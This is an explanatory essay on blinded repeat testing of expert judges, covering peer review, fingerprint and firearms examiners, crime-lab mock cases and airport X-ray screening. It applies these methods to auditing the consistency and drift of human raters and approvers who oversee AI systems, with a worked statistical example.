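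A designer could give the same judges half of the repeated cases in the original wording and half reworded. If the judges agree with themselves less often on the reworded half, the new wording may have changed their judgement, or they may have remembered and copied fewer of their earlier verdicts. A long gap before the retest helps, because once judges have forgotten both kinds of case, only the wording is left to explain the difference.

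A language model can paraphrase a case in seconds, so the designer can produce several versions and drop any that fail the check, though somebody still has to compare the facts line by line. The paraphrases may share a recognisable style. If the model paraphrases only the repeats, a judge might learn to spot them without remembering any case, so the designer should have it paraphrase the new cases too. She should do the same with the texts for the first reading, so that judges don't move from human prose to machine prose between the two sessions.

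### Published articles, submitted again

In *Peer-Review Practices of Psychological Journals* (1982), Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci disguised 12 articles that experts had already judged and sent each one back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. The articles came from 12 different journals and were written by psychologists at prestigious American departments. Peters and Ceci replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones and lightly reworded the titles, abstracts and opening paragraphs.

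Only 3 of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised the articles they handled, which ended the process for three of the 12 articles. The other nine went through review as if they were new. Sixteen of their 18 reviewers advised against publication, and the editors rejected eight of the nine, often because of what reviewers called serious flaws in the methods.

The disguise worked, but the new reviewers had less to remember than a judge in a retest would. They had not approved the articles themselves, so they could recognise one only if they had read it in the journal or heard about it. Someone who had spent hours reviewing the manuscript two years earlier might well have recognised it.

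Nobody judged the same article twice, so the rejections measure reproducibility across reviewers. Peters and Ceci also replaced well-known departments with unknown ones, which was more than a change of label because it may have influenced the reviewers.

They had also chosen only articles that had been accepted the first time, 12 in all. These journals rejected about 80% of submissions, so if the second decision had nothing to do with the first, about seven of the nine articles would have been rejected anyway. The actual number, eight, is close to that. With only nine articles, though, the result is also compatible with moderate agreement between the two sets of reviewers.

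## Repeats hidden in routine work, and what judges may be told

The reviewers whom Peters and Ceci tested thought they were handling ordinary submissions. Most judges in a retest know they are in a study, even when they don't know that some of the cases are repeats. People who know they are being observed may take more care than usual or avoid risky answers, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect.

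Forensic laboratories have some evidence that analysts make fewer errors when they know they are being tested. To keep their accreditation, laboratories must test their analysts regularly, usually with samples bought from a vendor, which the analysts know are tests. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1977 national study in which laboratories received both open tests and samples that resembled routine work. The laboratories made more errors on the samples that looked routine, both by missing things that were there and by reporting things that weren't.

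Behaving differently in a test is a particular problem if the first reading took place in ordinary work. Suppose a fingerprint examiner answers "inconclusive" on 20% of pairs in her casework, but on 30% when she knows she is being tested, because a wrong match would embarrass her. If a researcher takes 100 pairs from her casework and repeats them in an announced test, at least 10 of her verdicts will change, even if she is perfectly consistent within each setting. Hiding the repeats in her normal work removes this difference. Because she would then judge them as part of her job, it should also reduce dropout, which was severe in the firearms study.

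### Fingerprint examiners and their own old cases

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, secretly gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the same expert had declared a match in a criminal investigation about five years earlier. The experts had an average of 17 years' experience. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

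A few months before the experiment, the five had signed a form agreeing that the researchers could test them without their knowledge in the next 12 months. Then a colleague asked each of them to look at a pair of prints. The colleague said it was the pair that the FBI had got wrong after the Madrid train bombings, when it matched a print from the investigation to Brandon Mayfield, an innocent American. The researchers had made sure that none of the five knew Mayfield's print. They told the experts to ignore the story and judge only the prints, with no time limit.

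Only one expert called the pair a match again. Three now said the prints definitely didn't match, and one said there was too little information to decide. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, Charlton, who supervised a British police fingerprint laboratory, had been certain that examiners would stand by their earlier matches and had urged Dror not to waste his time.

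Every expert heard the misleading story, so the experiment can't show how many would have changed their minds without it. The fingerprint retest by Ulery and colleagues gives a rough idea. After seven months, examiners changed 11% of their correct individualizations, and 31% of those they had rated difficult. If each expert had an 11% chance of changing their verdict, the chance that at least four out of five would do so is about one in 1,500. At 31%, it is about one in 30. Verdicts have more time to drift over five years than over seven months, but the story almost certainly had an effect.

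We can't tell from the experiment how common the effect is. Dror and colleagues argue that their small sample matters little, because even if they had tested ten times as many experts and none of the additional ones had changed their decisions, about 10% would still have proved susceptible to misleading context. But Ulery's examiners changed their decisions at roughly that rate with no misleading context, so in a larger sample that result would not be evidence of bias.

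The researchers don't report asking the experts whether the prints looked familiar. That hardly matters here, because an expert who remembered her earlier match would normally have been more likely to repeat it. The story may also have hidden the repeat, since an expert who found the print familiar could have thought it was because the print was famous. But a story that suggests an answer can't be used to measure repeatability.

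### Separating context from inconsistency

Dror and Charlton ran a follow-up experiment the same year with a control condition. Charlton describes it in his doctoral thesis, *An Industrial Revolution for Fingerprint Science?* (2011). Six examiners each judged eight pairs from their own old cases, four that they had called matches and four that they had excluded. Half of the pairs in each group were difficult. Four of the eight pairs came with no extra information, and the other four came with a hint that contradicted the examiner's earlier verdict. For an old match, the hint might be that the suspect had been in police custody at the time of the crime. For an old exclusion, it might be that the suspect had confessed.

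| Earlier verdict | Changed with a hint | Changed without a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Exclusion | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Both | 4 of 24 | 2 of 24 |

Charlton attributes all four changes in the hint condition to the biasing context. But examiners also changed two verdicts without any hint, so about two of the four changes would probably have happened anyway. The context may therefore have caused only about two changes in 24 comparisons. If hints had no effect and the six changes fell at random among the 48 comparisons, at least four would land on the pairs with hints about one time in three.

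The evidence is slightly stronger for the old matches alone, where all four changes were in the direction of the hint or at least away from a match. Even so, chance would produce that contrast (4 of 12 against 1 of 12) about one time in six. None of the examiners who heard that the suspect had confessed changed an exclusion. One examiner made three of the six changes and two examiners made none. Five of the six changes were on difficult pairs.

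Without a hint, examiners changed 2 of 24 verdicts, or 8%, which is the useful figure for repeatability. This is close to the fingerprint retest's figures, but with so few comparisons the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 27%. The 8% also covers only pairs on which the examiner had first reached a definite verdict, so it excludes initial inconclusive answers, which in other studies were often the ones examiners changed.

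This experiment, which Charlton describes as covert, was less covert than the Madrid one. The head of the laboratory asked the examiners for their opinions and told them the answers were for an assessment project about problematic prints. They didn't know they had judged the pairs before, but they knew somebody would assess their answers, and the word "problematic" may have made them more cautious. They also received eight old pairs in a row.

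Charlton admits that even the pairs without hints had some context, and that the original judgements were made years earlier in a different setting. Any repeat taken from real work has the same problem. Leaving out a confession that the examiner knew about the first time could change her verdict, just as leaving out a medical history could change a radiologist's. It's easier to use cases from a laboratory that never tells its examiners such things.

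### Mock cases in a crime laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence mainly for the city's police, is one such laboratory. According to Forensic Resources' *The Blind Leading the Blind*, its managers stand between the police and the analysts and withhold irrelevant information, such as a confession. Because analysts don't deal directly with whoever sends the evidence, the laboratory can also slip invented cases into their queue. It began in 2015 with blood alcohol tests and later added drugs, firearms, fingerprints, DNA and digital evidence.

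A quality division, separate from the analysts' sections, prepares most of the mock cases, although the firearms managers make their own bullets. Staff first fill in a worksheet with an incident number from the police records system, a name and date of birth from a website that generates fake identities, and a Houston street address from an online map. To make the evidence for a drunk-driving case, they buy blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the vendor's label and seal the tubes in the kit that police officers use. For a burglary, a staff volunteer leaves fingerprints, which the laboratory has registered in the local database under a false name.

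The staff take most items to the police property room, which applies the usual barcode. Someone then requests the analysis in the name of a real police officer who has agreed to this. The staff also brief the officer on the case so that he can answer if an analyst calls with a question.

In *Blind testing in firearms*, Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) describe how staff mark bullets with ultraviolet ink that the examiner cannot see during the examination. Staff can tell afterwards which gun fired which bullet, even if the examiner has numbered the items her own way.

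By 2018 the target was for mock cases to equal about 5% of each section's completed work. According to Hundl and colleagues, analysts had completed 901 mock cases by the end of that year and spotted 51 of them as mock. But the 901 include 40 firearms verifications in which the examiners knew they were taking part. Excluding those, analysts spotted 51 of 861, or 5.9%.

| Section | Mock cases completed | Spotted | Share |
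|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12.0% |
| Drugs | 284 | 31 | 10.9% |
| Developing fingerprints on objects | 34 | 3 | 8.8% |
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 3.4% |
| Comparing fingerprints | 107 | 1 | 0.9% |
| DNA, digital, audio and video | 30 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the cues had nothing to do with what the analysts were judging. Some analysts noticed that the handwriting on a form was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with the wrong hand. Several blood kits arrived together with consecutive case numbers. A crowbar had fingerprints in places where nobody would hold it, and one record showed that the quality division had handled the evidence. Two analysts who sat near each other got almost identical readings from samples of the same drug and worked out why, so supervisors now give similar mock cases to people who don't sit together.

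Recognition in the usual sense played a smaller part. One firearms examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own reference collection. Another thought a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly concluded that the case was a mock one, but she had never examined that gun, so her answer would have counted as a false alarm in a recognition test.

Analysts who report a mock case and explain how they knew get a Starbucks gift card, and those who are wrong pay a dollar. The scheme works rather like a recognition probe built into normal work, with the advantage that the quality staff learn which cues to remove. The payoffs also affect how readily analysts report a suspicion. If the card is worth, say, $10, an analyst gains on average by reporting any case she thinks has more than a one-in-eleven chance of being a mock one. The 51 cases are therefore a reasonable guide to how often analysts had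 a real suspicion. To know how reliable those suspicions were, we would also need the number of real cases that analysts wrongly reported. Hundl and colleagues say the reward made analysts hyperaware of the programme, which is a drawback if the aim is to see how they normally behave.

### From mock cases to repeats

Every mock case in the Houston programme is meant to be new to the analyst, so the programme can show how well a laboratory disguises a test, but not how often analysts agree with themselves or whether they would remember a case they had already judged. A repeat would need the same paperwork as a mock case, and the laboratory would also have to stop other records from giving it away. For example, a fingerprint examiner who searches a database might find the print's old entry, with the name and date. The Houston team already has to keep its volunteers' prints out of searches of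 the state and federal databases, where their real names would come up.

Some evidence can't be retested reliably. When the quality staff resubmitted a cigarette dipped in the drug PCP, it contained too little of the drug for the analyst to detect. Hundl and colleagues think the PCP they had used was too dilute. Whatever the cause, an analyst who reports PCP the first time and nothing the second hasn't necessarily been inconsistent.

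The laboratory's normal checks are another obstacle. In the firearms section, a second examiner verifies every comparison, and the two discuss any disagreement before reporting. Neuman and colleagues found no wrong identifications or eliminations in 51 mock cases, but each conclusion was the joint opinion of two people. To measure one judge's consistency, researchers must record her verdict before a colleague sees it.

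Hidden cases also accumulate slowly. Those 51 firearms cases took five and a half years and involved 11 examiners, so each was the lead examiner on four or five on average. A judge who handles 40 cases a month and gets one repeat in 20 would need more than a year to reach 25 repeats. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like Houston's also needs at least two full-time staff. Repeats should cost less to make than mock cases, since the material already exists.

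### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports hide far more tests in routine work than laboratories do. Security screeners who check X-rays of baggage almost never see a bomb, and people tend to miss things that rare. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener then gets feedback on whether she found it.

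Many airports in the European Union also use the results to judge screeners. They take screeners off the job if they find too few of the projected threats, and let them return only after more training and a test (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

The system projects threat images from a finite library onto new bags. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, it projected each image an average of 376 times in a year. If 50 screeners worked there, each would see the same image seven or eight times a year on average, but less than once if there were 500 screeners. Feedback makes this worse than an ordinary repeat, because a screener who misses a threat then learns where it was.

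Screeners at that airport found 88% of the projected threats. The copying model shows how much this could owe to memory. If screeners always found the threats they knew by sight and found 80% of the rest, they would reach 88% by knowing 40% of the library:

0.40 + (0.60 × 0.80) = 0.88.

Riz à Porta and colleagues studied whether the projections look fake, not whether screeners remember particular images, so the 40% is only an illustration. An earlier study by Bassetti had reported that screeners recognise some projections because they look fake. Riz à Porta's team had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged that 24% contained a visual flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. At least one of these problems appeared in 34% of the images. The share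 was 8% when the software put the threat in a bag and 65% when it put the threat among loose items in a tray.

An obvious fake is easier to find than a real bomb, so Riz à Porta and colleagues expect the hit rate to overstate how many real threats screeners would catch. They still consider it suitable for comparing screeners, because those who find more projected threats also do better on a certification test. A test can rule out memory for the library by using unfamiliar threats. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, for example, researchers tested 124 screeners using only prohibited items that weren't in their airport's training system.

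An airport could check during daily work whether its screeners remember old threats by adding a batch of new ones every few months and comparing hit rates on the two. It would have to choose at random which threats to add first, since the newer ones might otherwise be harder to see.

### What to tell the judges

Researchers and employers have told judges very different amounts about hidden tests.

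| | What the judges knew | What they didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint retest | They were taking a test | They had judged the pairs before |
| Firearms study | The study would measure repeatability | Which packets were repeats |
| German study of radiologists | They were trying out a reporting tool | The second session would test their memory |
| Madrid experiment | A test could come within 12 months | When it came |
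| Houston laboratory | Some cases are mock cases | Which ones |
| Airport screening | Some threats are projections | Which ones, until they respond |

The German radiologists knew the least about their study. Fink and colleagues left the memory test out of the invitation so that no one would try to memorise the films. The radiologists gave informed consent, but without knowing the study's main purpose. An ethics committee exempted the study from formal review because the films were public and anonymous and the radiologists could take part anonymously. That seems fair, since doing badly had no consequences for a radiologist.

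Keeping a test secret from employees is harder to justify when their manager will see the results. Secrecy also tends to work only once, because somebody will talk after the first round. Staff who discover that their employer has been testing them without warning may start to suspect that every odd case is a test, and they may refuse to cooperate with the next study.

At the other extreme, the researcher can tell judges exactly when they will see repeats. This raises no problem of consent, but judges can then look up their old notes beforehand, and even honest ones may try harder to remember what they said. The result shows how consistent judges can be when they try, which may be much more consistent than they are in routine work.

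The compromise is to tell judges that repeats will occur but not when. The Madrid experiment did this with a signed form, and the firearms study with its invitation letter. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) also told the public in a press release that analysts in five sections don't know whether a case is real or a test.

A general warning that some cases may be repeats probably does little to weaken blinding, since forewarning made no clear difference to how many films radiologists recognised in a small experiment. Judges who know that repeats are rare also have little reason to trust a feeling of familiarity. Telling them the exact share of repeats is riskier when that share is high, as it was in the fingerprint retest.

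The warning may still make judges more careful with everything. Hundl and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that blind testing can cut error rates by as much as 46%, depending on how biased the analysts are and what penalties they face. If hidden testing is a permanent part of the job, this extra care doesn't distort the results, because judges behave the same way in tests as in their normal work. It does distort them if the first reading came before the announcement and the second came after it. A designer can avoid this by announcing the programme, letting judges get used to it and only then starting to collect cases for later repetition.

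Penalties need more thought for repeats than for mock cases. On a mock case, an analyst does best by getting the right answer, but on a repeat, a judge who fears punishment for changing her mind does best by giving her old answer, even if she now thinks it was wrong. She also has a reason to keep private notes so that she can look it up. It would be better to use the results for training, or to publish them only for the group, and to tell judges so at the start. If an employer disciplines individuals on the basis of hidden repeats, the repeats will probably become less informative.

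Staff may accept the tests more easily if they benefit from them. Hundl and colleagues count the analysts' involvement among the main reasons for their programme's success, and note that analysts can cite the results when they testify in court. Volunteers are easier to deal with than people who are required to take part, but a study that relies on them may end up with the most confident judges. Dror and colleagues could use only experts who had volunteered and whose old files they could obtain secretly, which is partly why they had just five.

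Repeats taken from real work raise the question of what to do if the verdict changes. No one's conviction depends on the Houston mock cases, but the pairs in the Madrid experiment came from real criminal investigations, and three experts contradicted evidence they had earlier given to the police. The researchers could be fairly confident that the original matches were right, because two other experts had already confirmed them. A laboratory or hospital that draws repeats at random from its files can't be as confident in the original verdicts. Before it sends out the first repeat, it should decide who will review a case if the second verdict differs, and tell the judges that such cases will be reviewed.

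## Blinded repeats in audits of people who oversee AI

Companies that build AI systems also rely on people who make judgments all day. Some pick the better of two answers to the same question, and developers train the model on thousands of these choices, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Others decide whether an answer is harmful, or whether an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) may take an action such as deleting a file.

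An overseer's standards may shift after months of reviewing an AI's work. Someone who has approved a thousand harmless deletions may stop reading the next one closely. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, looked for this kind of drift in themselves. Two of them labelled 1,000 uses of "rather than" in research papers as annoying or legitimate, because they suspected that AI writing tools had made the phrase a tic. They point out that reading many examples, forming ideas about them and getting tired can all change what a person notices, and one of the two reported such effects. They also cite earlier research showing that how common something is affects how readily people apply its label. An overseer who now rarely sees harmful answers might start to call milder ones harmful.

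A company can check whether an overseer's judgment has drifted by putting some of her early cases back into her queue, without telling her which ones, and comparing her new verdicts with the old ones.

### What a changed verdict shows

Suppose an overseer blocked an agent's request to email a customer list to a contractor in September, then approves the same request in December. Either her standard has shifted or she is inconsistent on requests of this kind. If many verdicts change in the same direction, a shifted standard is more likely. We can't tell from the comparison which verdict was right.

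An overseer who changes her verdict on a repeated case may have become careless, but she may also have learned something. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), researchers had people label the same texts before and after a long labelling job to study how their competence developed, so they treated a changed label as possible progress. Keswani and colleagues, whose participants chose between kidney patients, ask whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier preference, her later one or neither. Their answer depends on whether she has adopted new values or was just tired. An auditor faces the same problem, and needs someone else to judge the cases where an overseer's verdict changed, without seeing either verdict.

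An unchanged verdict proves even less, since an overseer who approves everything always agrees with herself. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives a subtler example. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, they can both be perfectly consistent while answering different questions.

The company's rules may also have changed between the two readings. If a new policy allows sharing customer lists with contractors, the December approval is correct. The auditor should leave out such cases or count them separately.

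### How often raters repeat their own judgements

Raters of AI outputs rarely judge the same case twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on natural language processing (the study of how computers handle language) and found 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation, where people have long scored machine output. Most of the papers that gave enough detail repeated the items within a single session, when people could easily remember them. Two teams compared different gaps between judgments, one from a few minutes to a few days and the other from a week to a month, and both found that people became less consistent as the gap grew.

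Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own retest. They paid crowdworkers to label 200 short texts, 50 for each of four tasks such as spotting offensive language, and asked them to label the same texts again two weeks later. Of the 30 who started, 16 finished both rounds, and they repeated 74.2% of their labels. The rate ranged from 69.2% for judging sentiment to 80.5% for deciding whether a word refers to something. Two different people gave the same label 66.7% of the time. The researchers had picked texts that earlier annotators disagreed about, so an ordinary mix would probably have given higher figures. The texts weren't AI outputs, but similar studies of AI outputs have followed.

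*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Participants chose between two AI answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate from 1 to 5 how similar two AI answers were, and later showed them some pairs again with the answers in reverse order. Zamaraeva and colleagues repeated 40 items from early in each annotator's batch, giving them new identifiers and mixing them in with later items.

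| Study | What people judged | Gap | Same verdict again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Short texts, four tasks | 2 weeks | 74.2% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Which of two AI answers is better | 3 days | 68.0% (51 of 75) |
| Qiu and colleagues | Similarity of two AI answers | "Substantial" | 67% to 79% (16 to 19 of 24) |
| Zamaraeva and colleagues | A phrase in research papers, many probably written with AI help | Later in the same batch | 80% (128 of 160) |

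People who judge text, including AI text, change their verdict on roughly a fifth to a third of repeats. The samples are small and the scales differ, so the order of the rows means little. People may be more consistent when their preference is stronger. The ChatGPT users stuck to 74% of the choices they first rated "much better" and 59% of those they first rated "slightly better", although with 75 comparisons this difference could be chance. None of Qiu's raters moved by more than one point on a repeat, while two different raters of the same pair were more than one point apart in 16% to 22% of comparisons.

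Ghafouri and colleagues found less reassuring examples in two existing sets of ratings from 0 to 100. In one of them, PRISM, 683 pairs of ratings each came from one person judging nearly identical exchanges with a chatbot, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs. One person gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Nobody designed these repeats as a test, so they aren't a clean measure of repeatability, but they suggest that some of the inconsistency comes from questions on which people have no real opinion.

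In the other set, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. Raters who were less consistent than the median also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower. Removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. The study compares different people and doesn't follow anyone over time, so it doesn't show that raters become lenient when they stop paying attention. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may also come from the scale, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

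Raters seem to be more consistent in their overall verdicts than in their reasons for them. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (Rios, Fischer and Ebling, 2026), two professionals rated film narration for blind viewers, some written by AI and some by people. On repeated samples, kappa for the overall star rating was 0.72 for the Italian rater and 0.80 for the German one, but kappa for the error "contextual gap" was only 0.04. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and, months later, divided them in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. An audit should therefore record separately whether the overseer approved the case, which passage worried her and what she called the problem, because a change of label could otherwise be mistaken for a change of standard.

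All of these checks were done within single research projects, mostly on people recruited for the study or on the researchers themselves. None re-tests working reviewers as a standing programme, the way the Houston laboratory keeps sending mock cases to its analysts. Ghafouri and colleagues say that in the more widely used RLHF datasets the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

### Why cases from AI oversight are harder to disguise

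An overseer can identify a repeated case by searching for a sentence from it, which a radiologist can't do with a shadow on a scan. The table lists the main differences between the two jobs and what an auditor might do about each.

| What differs | Countermeasure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cases are long texts, code or transcripts, full of details to remember | Change names, file paths and wording | Untested on AI transcripts |
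| Searchable logs hold the earlier verdicts | New case numbers, and no access to her own old verdicts | Researchers hide old verdicts as a matter of course, but blocking a working log is untested |
| An AI assistant may remember the case or look it up | A fresh session without access to the archive, and the original advice shown again | Untested |
| Colleagues discuss memorable cases | Leave out cases they discussed, and give each repeat to one overseer at a time | The Houston laboratory separates people who get similar mock cases, but it is untested for repeats |
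| Outputs of an old model look dated | Mix in other old cases from the same model | Untested |
| The overseer may know how the case ended | Leave out cases with a known outcome, and count them | Researchers withhold results between readings, but leaving out cases is untested |

A transcript of an agent's work can run to hundreds of steps, and an odd file name or strange request in any of them could make it memorable. The overseer also spends longer on it than a radiologist spends on a film. Rewording removes some of these details, but it can also change the verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who gave scores of 100 and 0 to two wordings of much the same request, about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Renaming things in code can have the same effect, since a function called "delete_backups" sounds more alarming than the same function called "clean_up". As with any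 paraphrase, the auditor has to try each reworded case on judges who have never seen the case.

Seeing an old verdict can influence a new one even when the old one is plainly wrong. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters of machine translation worked from existing error marks, some of which the researchers had invented and placed where no human rater had found an error. The researchers expected raters to keep almost none of the invented marks, but raters kept more than expected. Raters also agreed with each other more often when they worked from earlier marks, which the researchers take as a sign of better quality. That may be a good reason to show old verdicts in daily work, but showing them in a retest would make judges look more consistent than they are.

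Rewording a case hides it from a search for an exact phrase but not from a search by meaning, so the auditor also has to keep the old case out of the overseer's search results. Logs can record whether the overseer opened the old file, whereas a hospital has no record of what a radiologist remembers.

**AI assistants.** Many overseers could use an AI assistant that summarises a case or recommends a verdict. If it remembers the case, it may tell her what she decided last time. Even if it remembers nothing, it can make her look steadier than she is. Suppose she follows its recommendation on 60% of cases, and would repeat her own verdict on 80% of the others. If it recommends the same thing both times, she agrees with herself on

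0.60 + (0.40 × 0.80) = 92%.

The copying model also applies when a judge follows an AI assistant instead of her memory, which hides any drift in her own judgment on those cases. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) describes raters who worked with AI help and repeated the task after two months to measure their self-consistency. Such a figure measures the consistency of the rater and the assistant together.

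If the company has replaced the assistant between the two readings, the overseer may change her verdict because the advice changed. The auditor can avoid this by storing the original advice and showing it again. To find out whether the overseer's own judgement has drifted, the company needs some cases that she judged without an assistant both times, and it has to plan for these from the start.

Judges may recognise an old case because colleagues have talked about it, and the cases people talk about are usually the strange or serious ones. An auditor can search the team's messages for a case number and drop any case that comes up, but this removes the hardest cases and leaves routine ones, which are much easier to judge consistently. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a researcher who analysed the grammar of medieval Latin documents and met the same stock phrases again weeks or months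 later, with no record of the earlier decisions. The decisions matched more than 99% of the time. According to the paper, this is an upper limit on consistency across all the documents, because stability is easiest where the text repeats itself. An audit made up of routine file deletions would overstate judges' consistency in the same way.

If the company has replaced its AI model since the first reading, the old model's answers may sound different from everything else in the queue. Zamaraeva and colleagues had several OpenAI models write research papers from the same abstracts. For abstracts from 2026, GPT-4o used "rather than" 0.28 times per 1,000 words, while the much newer GPT-6-sol used it 2.24 times. Qiu and colleagues compared 18 models on 25 features of their writing and found that the models differed most clearly in how they open and close an answer. They also found that newer models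 vary less from one answer to the next. An overseer could therefore recognise the old model from the first line of an answer, even if the middle had been reworded. It's simpler to include plenty of other cases from the same model that she has never seen, so that the style alone doesn't reveal a repeat.

**Known outcomes.** *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) summarises psychological research showing that judgements people make on the spot can differ from those they make after living with the consequences. Overseers may see an incident report when an action they approved goes wrong, but a blocked action has no consequences to report. An overseer who learns that one of her approvals caused damage will probably block the same action next time, which would look like a drift towards strictness. Leaving such cases out avoids the problem, but then the only approvals repeated are those that turned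 out well or that nobody checked. The auditor should publish how many cases she left out for this reason.

### A worked audit

Suppose an overseer approves or blocks 40 actions by AI agents each working day. She knows that repeats will sometimes occur, but not when. The audit starts 12 weeks after her first verdicts, a longer gap than most guidelines recommend. By then she has judged about 2,400 similar cases, which should have made the early ones harder to remember.

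The auditor leaves out early cases that colleagues discussed or that led to an incident, then draws 60 of the rest at random. The full three-week schedule follows.

| Cases | Number |
|---|---|
| Repeats in the original wording | 30 |
| Repeats with new wording | 30 |
| Old cases that only colleagues judged, half of them reworded | 180 |
| Current cases | 360 |

One case in ten is a repeat, so at the German radiologists' rates a case that feels familiar would be a repeat 22% of the time. But if the overseer can tell old cases from current ones by their style, only the 240 old cases matter. One in four of those is a repeat, so an old case that feels familiar is a repeat 45% of the time. With only 60 of the colleagues' cases instead of 180, it would be 71%. The drawback of adding more of them is that 240 of the 600 verdicts no longer decide anything. The same share of repeats and colleagues'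 cases is reworded, so the overseer can't use new wording to tell them apart, and the auditor doesn't have to change the current cases.

When a reviewer approves a repeated request, the system must not run it, but the screen has to behave as if the request had run. If the agent normally replies within a few seconds, getting no reply would reveal that the request is a repeat.

The random draw keeps ordinary wavering from being mistaken for drift. Suppose the auditor had chosen only cases that the overseer first blocked, 60 in all. If she wavered on 20% of them without any drift, she would approve 12 the second time, and the audit would record a 20-point shift towards leniency. With a random draw, wavering in one direction cancels out wavering in the other, leaving only drift.

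Suppose she originally approved 36 of the 60 cases, and the second verdicts are as follows.

| | Now: approve | Now: block | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First: approve** | 33 | 3 | 36 |
| **First: block** | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| **Total** | 42 | 18 | 60 |

She changed 12 verdicts, 9 towards leniency and 3 towards strictness. Her agreement with herself is 48 out of 60, or 80%, which is about as good as the raters in the published studies managed. The number of changes is therefore unremarkable, and the evidence of drift is in their direction. She approved 60% of the cases the first time and 70% the second, so the net shift is

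(9 − 3) / 60 = 10 points.

If she copied a fifth of her old verdicts from memory (m = 0.20), the copying model says that the audit caught only 80% of the real shift, which was

10 / (1 − 0.20) = 12.5 points.

The same correction lowers her consistency. Without memory she would have agreed with herself on

(0.80 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 75%.

Chance matters more than memory here. McNemar's test, which Zamaraeva and colleagues used on their own repeats, uses only the changed verdicts and gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven. With 12 changes, a split of 9 to 3 or worse happens about 15% of the time. The 95% margin of error on the net shift is about 11 points either way, so the real shift before any correction could be anywhere from 1 point towards strictness to 21 points towards leniency. If 15% of her verdicts really move towards leniency and 5% towards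 strictness, an audit would need about 155 repeats to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift, compared with a chance of about 40% with 60 repeats.

So this audit can't establish that one overseer has drifted, and a company that disciplined her over it could easily be acting on luck. The design works better for a team. If ten overseers each judged 60 repeats and together changed 90 verdicts towards leniency and 30 towards strictness, the net shift would still be 10 points, but the margin of error would fall to about 3.5 points. After the correction for memory, the shift would be between roughly 8 and 17 points. This is the team's average, and some members may not have drifted at all.

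The reworded cases also need a team of overseers, because one person's results are too imprecise to show whether the new wording changed any verdicts. Comparing 30 reworded repeats with 30 originals gives a margin of error of about 20 points for one overseer and about 6 points when the results of ten are pooled.

The 180 cases from colleagues hide the repeats and also measure the team's drift. If the auditor distributes the old cases at random among the ten overseers, each case has a verdict from 12 weeks ago and one from now, both by people seeing it for the first time. If the team approved 60% then and approves 72% now, the 12-point difference can't be due to anyone's memory. With 1,800 such pairs, the margin of error is about 3 points, slightly smaller than for the repeats. This is the same rotation of cases as in the January and April example with films X and Y, and it is probably better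 than the repeats for measuring a team's drift. The repeats are still needed to measure how consistent each overseer is.

### Estimating memory with a recognition probe

The value of 0.20 for m was an assumption. The auditor can set a rough upper limit on m by asking the overseer afterwards which cases she recognised.

When all the verdicts are final, the auditor shows her the 60 repeats and 60 of her colleagues' old cases, shuffled together. She has now seen all 120 at least once in the past three weeks, so asking whether she has seen them before would be useless. Instead, the question is, "When this case came up in the last three weeks, did you think you had already judged it?" Suppose she says yes to 24 of the repeats and 15 of the others. Her hit rate is 0.40 and her false-alarm rate is 0.25, so the guess-corrected rate is

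R = (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

She can deliberately copy her old verdict only on cases she recognises, so m is between 0 and 0.20. The real shift is between 10 points, if she copied no verdicts, and 12.5 points, if she copied her verdict on every case she recognised.

This ceiling is uncertain. With 60 cases of each kind, R could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.40, and at 0.40 the shift would be nearly 17 points. She may also have recognised a case on the second day and forgotten doing so by the end of the third week, which would make R too low. The probe also can't detect implicit memory, which could make m higher than R.

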